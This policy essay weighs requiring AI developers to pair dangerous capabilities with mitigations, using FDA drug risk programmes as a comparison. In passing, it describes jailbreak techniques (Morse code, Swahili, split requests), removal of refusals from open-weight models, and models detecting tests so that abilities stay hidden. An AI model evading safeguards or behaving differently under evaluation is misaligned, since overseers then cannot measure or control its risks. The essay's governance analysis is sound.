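# Should mitigations be required to ship with new AI capabilities?

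## What would the requirement ask of an AI developer?

A pairing requirement would allow an AI developer to release a model with a new dangerous capability only together with measures that contain the danger. Drug regulators have used a similar approach for years, sometimes approving a hazardous drug on condition that its maker also runs a safety programme and keeps monitoring for harm after sale. Whether to treat AI the same way has become a practical question because some of the capabilities that AI companies now sell are as useful to criminals as to legitimate customers.

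On November 5, 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds flaws in software and writes exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that, according to OpenAI, researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and to build exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those Linux vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. The exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it. A firm that runs Linux servers could use this information to fix the vulnerabilities, and a ransomware gang could use it to attack those servers.

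Someone has to decide what must be ready when a new model is, and a pairing requirement would take part of that decision away from the developer. OpenAI could have sold GPT‑6 Cyber to anyone or not released it, but it chose to sell the model first to a small group of approved security customers. Its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has argued that little in today's AI governance would reliably force the next developer in that position to hold back.

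### Capability, release and mitigation

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because a model that can write an exploit may refuse when a user asks plainly and comply when the user rephrases the request.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds danger to the definition, limiting it to highly capable general models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It uses "could" because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a rule that covered only models with proven dangerous abilities would start too late. The definition excludes narrow systems,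 such as one that only searches for toxic molecules, but includes general models adapted to a dangerous speciality, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI based on the general-purpose GPT-6.

Release means making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own products, and that access can be full or limited. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to offer its general model Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full power in cybersecurity. A rule that applies "before release" therefore has to specify which release it means. It also has to specify how it treats models a company uses only in-house, since the ordinary definition does not cover them.

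A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts mitigations into five types by technique. Sorting them by where they are applied is more useful for a rule, because that determines whom a regulator can hold responsible when they fail.

### Inside the model, around it, and out in society

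Some mitigations are built into the model, and the standard example is training it to refuse harmful requests. Developers collect examples of such requests with the answers they want, train the model to imitate those answers, and then adjust it further using human or AI ratings of its replies. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) acknowledges that this method changes surface behaviour without removing the underlying ability. Later training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusal training. Developers can instead try to keep the knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data, but the biology that helps people modify pathogens also helps them design vaccines.

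Other mitigations run outside the model, on the developer's servers. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Developers can also check who their customers are, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and limit the riskiest functions to a few people. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels of access, as Shao reported. Daybreak Blue supports defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, while Daybreak Red allows simulated attacks. Identity checks can even replace refusals, though this is sensible only if the vetting is good. Google, for example, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber guardrails, because those guardrails also block legitimate security work.

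The remaining mitigations are changes to society. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a chain of events in which a capability is developed, spreads and is used harmfully, causing a first harm and then wider damage. Refusals and classifiers act early in this chain. Adaptation, in the paper's terms, takes the capability and its spread as given and acts later, by making misuse harder, limiting the harm an attack does or repairing the damage.

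For example, a developer could be required to give defenders early access to a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a programme for securing critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them rather than by finding them. The figure counts vulnerabilities found, which remain a risk until they are patched.

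Another example comes from biology, where firms that make DNA to order can screen sequences and customers so that someone who gets a recipe for a pathogen from an AI model still cannot buy the parts. A pairing requirement is difficult to apply here because an AI developer does not run the DNA firms. A rule could oblige the developer to share information, fund defences or wait while others prepare, but it could hardly make the developer responsible for the screening itself. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence on how well measures of this kind work against AI risks.

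### Jailbreaks and open weights

Releasing a model with safeguards gives less assurance than it seems to, partly because people can jailbreak current models, which means prompting them in ways that get past the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe users who put harmful requests into Morse code or Swahili, or split them into innocent-looking questions spread over several conversations. Developers have since blocked many of these methods, but attackers keep finding others. A single crowd-sourced project gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

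The other is the open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own machines, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home, where the developer's classifiers and identity checks don't apply. Users can also strip out the refusals, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, early access can give defenders a head start of about that length.

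A rule that only required developers to have safeguards could be met with safeguards that simple techniques usually defeat. Z.ai considered its GLM-5.3 model so good at exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) attacked those safeguards with simple techniques in simulated tests and got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, but that comparison deserves some caution because Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

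### Four different demands

Requiring a developer to ship mitigations with new capabilities can mean at least four things: requiring it to have a written plan, to show before release that the mitigation works, to report on the mitigation after release, or to withdraw the product if the mitigation fails. A government can impose any of these without the others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats approval or filing, legally required mitigation, arrangements for suspension or withdrawal, and corporate disclosure as distinct parts of a country's control over AI deployment.

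The four demands fall between a pure transparency rule and full approval. Under a pure transparency rule, a developer must publish what it does about risk and what it found, so one that tested nothing and installed no mitigations could comply by saying so. Under full approval, a regulator weighs all of a product's benefits against all of its risks, then permits or forbids its sale.

The mildest form of the requirement is a written plan. The developer must state which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards apply once a model reaches a given level of ability, known as a capability threshold. Many companies already publish such plans, called safety frameworks. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has a policy that a model that triggers its danger tests may go into wide use only with mitigations, but the policy left the full set of mitigations for later, according to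 the extracts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A duty to plan goes beyond transparency because a developer with no plan cannot comply, though one with a poor plan still might. It falls well short of approval, since no outsider has to agree with the plan.

Requiring proof before release would change much more for a developer than a transparency rule. A developer whose classifier fails its test can still launch under a transparency rule if it publishes the failure, but it cannot launch if proof is required. Testing would therefore have to finish before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, too late to stop Z.ai from releasing the weights on June 16.

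The duty of proof is still narrower than approval. The developer has to show that a named safeguard holds against a named danger, and nobody judges whether the model is worth having. In practice the two are hard to separate, because no safeguard stops every attack. Someone has to set a pass mark, which means deciding how much harm is tolerable in return for how much use. In the industry practice that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A pairing requirement would have to move that judgement to someone else, or at least let someone else check it. The tests are also getting harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden until after launch.

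That is a good reason to want reporting after release. A document published at launch contains only what the developer knew then. A reporting duty requires the developer to keep looking for new jailbreaks and signs of real misuse, and to report what it finds even when the news is bad. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards whenever significant new information about a model appears. This duty begins once the product is on sale, unlike approval, which determines whether it can be sold. The duty produces less information about open-weight models, because the developer cannot see how people use downloaded copies.

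The strongest demand would be to withdraw a model when its safeguard fails. Under a transparency rule, a company could disclose the failure and keep selling the model. Under a withdrawal duty, it would have to stop, even if the model's benefits still outweighed its risks overall, which is the test a regulator would use to approve it. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-6 Cyber within hours by closing accounts, but Z.ai can't recall GLM-5.3 because its weights are public. A rule with a withdrawal duty would therefore have to ban open-weight release above some threshold or accept a substitute for withdrawal, such as much stronger proof before release that the safeguards work.

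A pairing requirement corresponds to the middle of the outcomes that Anderljung and colleagues consider for a risky model, deployment with appropriate safeguards. They also discuss licensing, which is much closer to an approval requirement because a developer needs permission to deploy a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Any duty of proof needs a test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that developers should test each model twice. The pre-mitigation test measures what the model can do without safeguards, and the post-mitigation test measures whether the safeguards hold, including against people trying to break them.

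They illustrated the point with four models that were prominent at the time. To measure capability, they used chemistry questions that probe potentially dangerous knowledge but are mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be weapon maker might send and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
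|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

o1 was safe because it refused, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was safe partly because it knew less. Measuring compliance alone hides this difference and makes the two models look equally safe. If a thief stole the weights of both, or a new jailbreak defeated both sets of refusals, o1 would be more dangerous. The numbers themselves are weak evidence, because Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards and used the mild questions as a substitute. They also chose their cut-offs (60% for knowledge, 20% for compliance) arbitrarily, and newer models have since replaced all four that they tested.

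The distinction still matters for a rule, because the pre-mitigation result determines whether the requirement applies to a model and the post-mitigation result determines whether the developer has met it. A developer that reports only the post-mitigation result could credit its safeguards when the model simply lacks the dangerous capability, which its next model may have. For open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, the pre-mitigation result is the better guide to the risk. Bowen and colleagues found that most companies reported only one of the two results, and they recommended giving government institutes access to models without safeguards so that someone outside the company could check.

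### Why the comparison is with drugs

Drugs are the usual comparison because they pose the same problem. The property that makes a medicine work is often the one that makes it dangerous, so the regulator cannot remove the danger without losing the benefit. It can, however, attach conditions to the sale. In the United States, these can include a REMS, a safety programme that the Food and Drug Administration can require when a warning on the label is not enough. Such programmes have been running for years, so they have a record that researchers can examine, which AI safeguards mostly lack.

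For the comparison to support a pairing requirement, that record would have to show that the programmes reduced harm, not just that companies filed the paperwork. It would have to show that regulators could tell a working programme from a failing one, and that companies carried out the studies they had promised. The reasons for any success would also have to apply to AI. A drug stays the same molecule after approval and usually reaches the patient through a doctor and a pharmacist, either of whom can refuse, whereas an AI developer may change its model every few months and sell it directly to the user.

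Drug regulators attach these conditions to approvals they could have withheld. If the conditions work mainly because the regulator can reject the whole product, then a pairing requirement for AI would be less effective without a similar approval system.

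## How does drug regulation attach a risk plan to an approval?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could refuse to approve a drug long before it could enforce the conditions it attached to an approval, so it relied on agreements with manufacturers. Clozapine, an antipsychotic that can dangerously lower a patient's white blood cell count, had a blood-testing programme from 1989. In 2005 the FDA gave such agreements a common name, Risk Minimization Action Plans (RiskMAPs), but gained no new power over them. Skyscape, a publisher of medical reference works, explains that the agency could obtain commitments only before it approved a drug and could not enforce them. A company therefore had much less reason to keep a programme running after approval than to promise one beforehand.

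The FDA had limited power over a drug once it was on sale. In 1999, for example, it approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. In a trial published the next year, patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller. The label carried no warning about this until April 2002, because the FDA could negotiate the wording with Merck but could not order it. Millions of people had taken the drug by September 2004, when Merck withdrew it after another trial found that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

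Rofecoxib was the best known of several such cases. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 as Congress's response to these cases. The Act let the FDA require label changes, post-approval studies and a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). A REMS can closely resemble a RiskMAP, but a company that fails to comply with a REMS breaks the law.

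### The legal test

Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* section, the FDA can require a REMS when it decides that a drug's benefits will outweigh its risks only with one in place. Officials must consider six things:

- how many people are likely to use the drug
- how serious their disease is
- how much the drug is expected to help
- how long treatment lasts
- how serious the known or possible harms are, and how often they occur in such patients anyway
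- whether the active substance is new

The law sets no weights or cut-offs for deciding whether a drug needs a risk plan, so two officials could reasonably disagree about the same drug. Only officials senior enough to approve a drug may make the decision.

The FDA can also impose a REMS on a drug already on sale if new safety information shows that the drug needs one. The company then normally has 120 days to propose the REMS. This power covers dangers that become clear only after a drug reaches the market, as rofecoxib's did.

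The FDA decides which elements the programme must have, and the company drafts the programme and submits it with its application. The agency normally has 180 days to act on the proposal. After approval the company runs the programme, but doctors, pharmacists and hospitals do most of the daily work, so the company is legally responsible for what happens in workplaces it does not run. It has some leverage over them, because a programme can bar pharmacies that have not signed up from selling the drug.

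Each REMS targets a specific serious risk, while the label covers ordinary side effects. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* page gives the example of Zyprexa Relprevv, a long-acting antipsychotic injection. After fewer than 1% of injections, patients become heavily sedated or delirious, and some fall into a coma. In clinical studies these symptoms appeared within three hours. The programme therefore allows only certified facilities to give the injection, and they must be able to watch each patient for at least three hours and treat a reaction. This safeguard fits the danger unusually well because the FDA knew when the harm would occur and what staff could do about it.

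### What a REMS can contain

The only required part of a REMS is a timetable for assessing it. The FDA can add a patient leaflet, called a Medication Guide, or a communication plan under which the company writes to doctors about the risk. For drugs that people may abuse or overdose on, it can also require special packaging or a safe means of disposal.

The strictest measures are the elements to assure safe use (ETASU), which control who can prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. The law sets a higher bar for requiring them. The FDA must find that the drug works but that, without these elements, it would have to refuse or withdraw approval. AAFP's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, which explains the FDA's view to family doctors, describes the programmes as a way to allow drugs whose risks would otherwise exceed their benefits.

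The law lists six kinds of ETASU. The examples below come from programmes examined in *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* (Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato, 2021).

| What the FDA can require | Example | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Trained or certified prescribers | Alosetron, for severe irritable bowel syndrome | Bowel damage from poor blood supply |
| Certified pharmacies or clinics | Sublocade, an injection for opioid addiction | Patients injecting it into a vein |
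| Use only in certain settings | Dsuvia, a strong opioid painkiller | Slowed breathing after accidental exposure |
| Proof of safe conditions before dispensing | Clozapine, which required a blood count | Loss of white blood cells |
| Monitoring of each patient | Tolvaptan, for kidney disease | Liver injury |
| A registry of patients | Inotersen, for a hereditary nerve disease | Bleeding and kidney damage |

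Most programmes combine several of these. Tolvaptan's original programme had every element except a restriction on the setting.

The law limits the restrictions, known as ETASU, that the FDA can place on a drug. They must be proportionate to the risk and must not unduly obstruct access, particularly for people who have life-threatening diseases or live far from a clinic. As far as practicable, they must also resemble the rules for similar drugs and fit the systems pharmacies already use. Within 30 days of imposing a restriction, the FDA must publicly explain how it will reduce the risk. A manufacturer that controls who may handle its drug could keep it from rivals, so the law also forbids companies to use their safety programmes to block generic competitors.

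### Checking, changing and ending a programme

A company must assess its REMS 18 months after approval, again by three years and again in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for more assessments, and *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* (Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato, 2020) found that reports are often due at six months, twelve months and then every year. The company must report how far the programme is meeting each goal. Companies generally draft the list of measurements before approval, and the FDA publishes it in the approval letter. The list might include the number of pharmacies trained and the rate of serious bleeding among patients.

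The law sets the dates of these assessments but not the methods. In 2013 the health department's inspector general questioned whether the FDA had the evidence to judge if the programmes were meeting their goals.

A company may propose changes to its REMS at any time, with reasons, and the FDA can order it to propose a change within 120 days, either to improve safety or to reduce the burden on the health system. By the time the FDA launched a public database of the programmes in 2023, it had approved nearly 300 REMS and more than 700 modifications to them, which suggests that regulators expect to revise a programme after approving it.

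Removing a risk plan can take much longer. In November 2024, the FDA asked its advisers whether the gaps in care that had justified clozapine's blood-testing programme in 1989 still existed. Most thought not, and the agency then decided that the programme was no longer necessary. *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025) presents this as a success for the FDA's new method of reviewing programmes, which sets out the assumptions behind each one so that officials can check them later. That is partly fair, but Toyserkani works for the FDA and the review came 35 years after the programme began.

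Endothelin receptor antagonists, a class of drugs used for high blood pressure in the lungs among other conditions, caused malformations in animals, so the FDA required safety programmes to prevent pregnancies among patients. After two decades, reports on patients who took the drugs while pregnant had not shown the pattern of malformations seen in animals, according to the FDA's *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist REMS Information*. In April 2025 the agency ended three of these programmes, though the drugs' labels still carry a warning not to take them during pregnancy. It kept the liver-safety programmes for two other drugs in the class.

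The FDA has lifted risk plans sooner for newer treatments. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*, reported that in June 2025 the FDA ended the plans for six cancer treatments made from patients' own immune cells, about eight years after approving the first of them. The plans had required hospitals to keep tocilizumab, a drug for a dangerous immune reaction, immediately available on site. Experience with the treatments had given the FDA a better understanding of their risks.

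### Penalties

The 2007 Act made it illegal for a company to ship a drug while breaching its REMS, and set fines of up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding. If the company persists after a written notice, the fine starts at $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days after that, up to $1 million a month and $10 million in total. The government has since raised these amounts for inflation.

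These are small sums for a successful drug. In 2021, Bristol Myers Squibb sold $12.8 billion of lenalidomide, a cancer drug with a REMS. The original $10 million maximum equals about seven hours of those sales.

Other laws can cost a company more. In 2017 Novo Nordisk agreed to pay about $58 million after the US Justice Department alleged that its sales staff had played down the cancer warning in the REMS for its diabetes drug Victoza. Most of the money settled claims that the company had caused government health programmes to pay for prescriptions they should not have covered. A pairing requirement for AI with fines on the scale of those in the 2007 Act would have little effect on a large developer unless the regulator could also stop sales.

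### A few strict programmes or a plan for every drug

REMS are rare. Huynh and colleagues report that about 4% of the drugs and biologics approved from 2014 to 2018 came with one. In May 2023 there were 63 active programmes, including 59 with ETASU, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023). By January 15, 2025, the total had risen to 73, including 69 with ETASU. The FDA has since ended the programmes described above and added others, including one for the myeloma drug iberdomide in August 2026, so today's total will differ.

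Most early REMS programmes only distributed information, often through a leaflet. The FDA later stopped treating every Medication Guide as part of a REMS, and it has ended most of the programmes that consisted only of a leaflet or letters to doctors. The leaflets remain part of the drugs' labelling. RAPS's *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* reported in 2024 that 67 of the 312 programmes ever created were still active. Today a REMS nearly always restricts how people can get the drug.

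In the European Union, a company must file a risk management plan with every application, whereas the FDA requires a REMS only for certain drugs, as *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation* explains. In the plan, the company lists the important risks it has identified, the ones it suspects and the information it lacks. If its trials excluded pregnant women, for instance, it must record that the drug's safety for them is unknown. It then describes the studies that will fill such gaps and the measures that will reduce the risks.

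Routine measures are enough for most medicines. These include the information for doctors, the leaflet in the box, the pack size and the rules on who may prescribe. Regulators add training materials, controlled distribution or a pregnancy prevention programme only when these are not enough, and the additions are much like a REMS. A European company therefore has to assess its drug's dangers in writing even when the drug needs no special restrictions.

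Rofecoxib shows why listing possible risks in a plan might be useful. When the FDA approved the drug in 1999, the heart risk was not well enough established to justify certifying doctors or registering patients. A system that requires risk plans only for the few drugs with proven serious dangers would probably have approved it with an ordinary label. A European-style plan could have listed heart attacks as a possible risk and committed Merck to a study, though that would have helped only if Merck had done the study promptly and someone had acted on the results.

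When every drug has a risk plan, the plans can become a formality. Virtually all new drugs in Canada come with one, even though submitting it at approval was voluntary when *Risk management plans and drug safety in Canada* appeared. The paper found that in 79% of cases the regulator, Health Canada, disclosed only that it had reviewed the plan and found it acceptable. The remaining statements often mentioned studies without defining them. The plans may be better than these summaries, but outsiders cannot tell. The plans also leave a lot to the manufacturer. The company that sells Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, developed a training course named after the brand, and some provinces require doctors to take it before prescribing the drug.

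The FDA reserves strict programmes for a few drugs, but it has not always chosen those drugs consistently. Brown, Kesselheim and Sarpatwari (2023), in *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs*, compared 11 programmes for drugs that can cause birth defects. Mycophenolate, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, carries a moderate to high risk according to fairly good human data, but its programme only recommended precautions. Precautions were compulsory for several drugs with little or no human evidence of harm. Brown and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have been lenient because few people take mycophenolate for its approved use. However, many others take it for lupus, a use the FDA has not approved.

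A regulator can combine the two approaches, as the European Union in effect does. This looks like the better system for AI because a new model's abilities are so hard to predict. Every frontier model could have a written plan listing what the developer has not tested, while costly safeguards would apply only above a capability threshold. Canada's experience suggests that the regulator should also publish enough of each plan for outsiders to judge it.

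### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is perhaps the drug with the strongest case for a strict programme. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1956, after limited animal studies suggested it was safe. Doctors then noticed a surge in babies born with shortened or missing limb bones, and in 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia linked the defects to thalidomide taken during pregnancy. About 10,000 affected children had been born by the time Germany and other countries withdrew the drug, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. The United States largely avoided these birth defects because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up the drug's application.

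In 1965 the physician Jacob Sheskin reported that thalidomide relieved a painful inflammation caused by leprosy. The drug now had a proven use, and its terrible side effect, birth defects, was completely avoidable if patients did not take it during pregnancy. The FDA approved it in 1998 with the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (STEPS), a programme that later became a REMS. NCODA (2026), an association of cancer-care professionals, describes the programme's aims as controlling access to the drug, teaching doctors, pharmacists and patients about the danger, and monitoring whether they followed the rules.

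STEPS required every patient to enrol. According to *Potential Use of Thalidomide in Glioblastoma Treatment*, a woman who could become pregnant had to test negative before treatment, use two methods of contraception and repeat the pregnancy test every four weeks. Men had to abstain from sex or use latex condoms, because the drug may pass into semen.

Today doctors prescribe thalidomide mainly for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two chemical relatives, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, have similar programmes. A woman who could become pregnant must start contraception at least four weeks before her first dose, unless she commits to abstinence. She generally needs two methods, and they cannot both be barrier methods, such as a condom and a diaphragm. Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues report that she must currently take two pregnancy tests before treatment, one a week for the first month and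 one every two to four weeks after that. The pharmacy cannot dispense the drug without a confirmed negative result.

The programme checks pregnancy testing much more strictly than contraception. Doctors and patients sign a statement that they understand the rules, but in Brown and colleagues' comparison only the programme for the acne drug isotretinoin made them record which methods the patient was using. Testing cannot make up for failed contraception, because thalidomide does most of its damage roughly three to five weeks after conception, and a woman who conceives just after a negative test may reach that period before her next one. Testing reliably keeps the drug from women already known to be pregnant, but preventing later pregnancies depends mostly on what patients do at home.

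The manufacturer's published results come from a survey of people taking thalidomide or lenalidomide, in which 96% reported following the birth-control rules and 98% understood the risk of birth defects, as Sarpatwari and colleagues recount in their study of patients. Both figures are encouraging, but patients may give a drug company the answers they think it wants, particularly when they need its permission to get their next prescription. The survey also did not measure how many women became pregnant while taking either drug, which is the outcome that matters most. Brown and colleagues, who compared the programmes' rules in detail, do not give that number either.

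Even a very low number of pregnancies would not show how much the programme had achieved. Few women who could become pregnant have multiple myeloma, so few pregnancies would be exposed to the drug under almost any rules. Thalidomide is also so notorious that many doctors would insist on contraception without being told to. Above all, the United States has no comparison group, because the FDA has never allowed general sale of the drug without the programme.

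Brazil is a rough comparison. Doctors there have long used thalidomide for leprosy, and babies with thalidomide injuries were still being born decades after the original disaster. The danger persisted even after it was widely known, which makes it more likely that the American controls have helped. But leprosy affects many more young women than myeloma does, and Brazil's health system also differs from the American one, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the controls.

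The programme probably prevents some injuries, since a pharmacist who withholds the drug after a positive test directly prevents further exposure. It is much less certain how much the full programme adds to a clear warning and a careful doctor, and the FDA has begun to remove parts of it. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that on November 23, 2026, the agency told the makers of thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide to loosen their programmes. Doctors will be able to let some patients test at home instead of visiting a clinic, and patients will no longer have to complete a survey before treatment. The tests will be just as frequent, and the pharmacy will still need a negative result.

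The old rules remain in force until the FDA approves the companies' proposals, for which it has set no deadline. Brown and colleagues argued in 2023 that regulators should follow up any such change to check that pregnancies do not increase. Comparing exposed pregnancies before and after the switch to home testing would give some indication whether the clinic visits had been preventing any, although with so few women at risk, there may not be enough pregnancies to tell.

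## Can the regulator tell whether a risk plan works?

The FDA often can't tell whether a REMS is reducing harm, even after years of reports from the manufacturers. Those reports mostly record whether people took the training and understood the rules, and the FDA has lacked the data to connect those results to injuries and deaths. Under a pairing requirement, a regulator that can't tell whether a safeguard works can only check that the developer has one.

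### The 2013 audit

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, raised the problem in a February 2013 audit, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*. Its auditors examined the 199 REMS that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2011. They read the manufacturers' assessments of 49 of them and the FDA's reviews of those assessments. Nearly half of the assessments lacked information that the FDA had asked for, and ten arrived late.

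The FDA judged that seven of the 49 programmes were meeting all their goals. The auditors also found that the FDA had no reliable method for measuring whether a programme worked, so it is uncertain whether those seven succeeded or the other 42 failed.

The agency could ask a company for specific evidence of a programme's effect but could not compel the company to supply it. It also missed its 60-day target for reviewing each assessment in every case except one, which left companies less time to make changes before their next report.

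The auditors made seven recommendations, and the FDA agreed with six. The seventh was that the FDA ask Congress for the power to enforce its assessment plans. The FDA took no position on this but said the idea deserved consideration if Congress reopened the law. The auditors did not close that recommendation, or one on reviewing assessments promptly, until March 31, 2025, when they marked both as implemented. The FDA only had to seek the new power, so closing the recommendation does not mean that Congress granted it. The FDA's target for reviewing an assessment had grown from 60 days to six months by 2020.

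### Rapid-acting fentanyl

The best-documented case is a group of painkillers containing fentanyl, an opioid 50 to 100 times as strong as morphine. They come as lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that patients absorb through the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden flares of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and have become tolerant to them. In people who aren't tolerant, any dose can slow breathing enough to kill. Patients count as tolerant if they have taken at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer.

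In December 2011 the FDA approved a joint REMS, one of the strict programmes, for all the manufacturers of these drugs. It began the following March. Doctors and pharmacies had to complete training and become certified before they could prescribe or dispense the drugs, and had to repeat the training every two years. Each patient had to sign a form with the doctor acknowledging the risks. The companies had to survey doctors, pharmacies and patients and report to the FDA every year.

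Two investigations later reconstructed what happened. One was a second audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020). The other, *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019) by Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, used 4,877 pages of FDA documents they obtained through a freedom-of-information request.

The surveys found that after a year, 87% of prescribers, 86% of pharmacists and 91% of patients knew that the drugs were unsafe for people without opioid tolerance. The companies then looked at insurance claims, which show what patients had been taking. According to Rollman and colleagues, the companies' December 2015 report showed that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had not filled enough opioid prescriptions to count as tolerant. The auditors put that year's figure at 42%. A year later it ranged from 35% to 55%,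 depending on the product.

Claims data can miss drugs that patients paid for in cash, so some of these patients may have been tolerant, but this is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap. The surveys are weaker evidence. The companies paid each respondent $125 and stopped each survey at about 300 responses, when fewer than 6% of the prescribers they had contacted had replied. Doctors who are willing to answer questions about the rules may well be more likely to follow them.

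Even these respondents did badly on some points. In the fourth year's survey, 106 of 310 prescribers said they prescribed the drugs to opioid-tolerant patients for long-term pain unrelated to cancer. Patients who stop their regular opioid must also stop the fentanyl, because their tolerance fades. Survey results published by the HHS Office of Inspector General show that five years into the programme, only 40% of patients and 41% of pharmacists knew this, against a target of 80%.

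The companies could warn, suspend or remove doctors who broke the rules. Yet from the second year onwards they reported no case of a doctor prescribing to a patient without tolerance, and they removed nobody for it. They looked for violations in their enrolment database, calls to the programme's helpline and reports from their own contractors. These sources would not normally show a patient's other prescriptions. The claims data would have shown them, but the companies did not analyse that data until the FDA asked.

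The FDA had also weakened one of the checks. Doctors originally signed a form that included the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgement, the FDA replaced that statement with one saying that the doctor understood what tolerance meant. The form then no longer recorded whether the patient was opioid tolerant, even though the patient's safety depended on it.

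### Four years of asking for better data

The FDA noticed the problem fairly early and responded each time by asking for more information. The dates here come from Rollman and colleagues.

| Companies' report | What it showed | FDA's reply | What the FDA wanted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2013 | 39% of surveyed prescribers used the drugs for long-term pain unrelated to cancer | August 21, 2014 | Tracking of doctors who prescribed to patients without tolerance, and a survey question about doctors' reasons |
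| December 26, 2014 | No improper prescribing detected | August 3, 2015 | An analysis of insurance claims, and the survey question again |
| December 28, 2015 | 51% of patients without tolerance | November 10, 2016 | A more detailed claims analysis and a meeting |
| December 28, 2016 | 35–55% without tolerance, by product | December 4, 2017 | Proof that the method for identifying tolerant patients was accurate |

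The HHS Office of Inspector General dates some of the reviews a few months earlier than the table, perhaps because the FDA finished them before sending them out. By the table's dates, the FDA took between seven and eleven months to send each reply, and in 2016 the companies received its comments only seven weeks before their next report was due.

In the last of these reviews, the FDA concluded that the programme was failing to meet its overall goal and most of its objectives. By then the programme had run for more than five years without substantial change. Each request was reasonable on its own, because a regulator should not redesign a national programme on poor data. But half the patients in the 2015 analysis appeared to be at risk of a fatal reaction, and the FDA could have required proof of tolerance while it waited for a better estimate.

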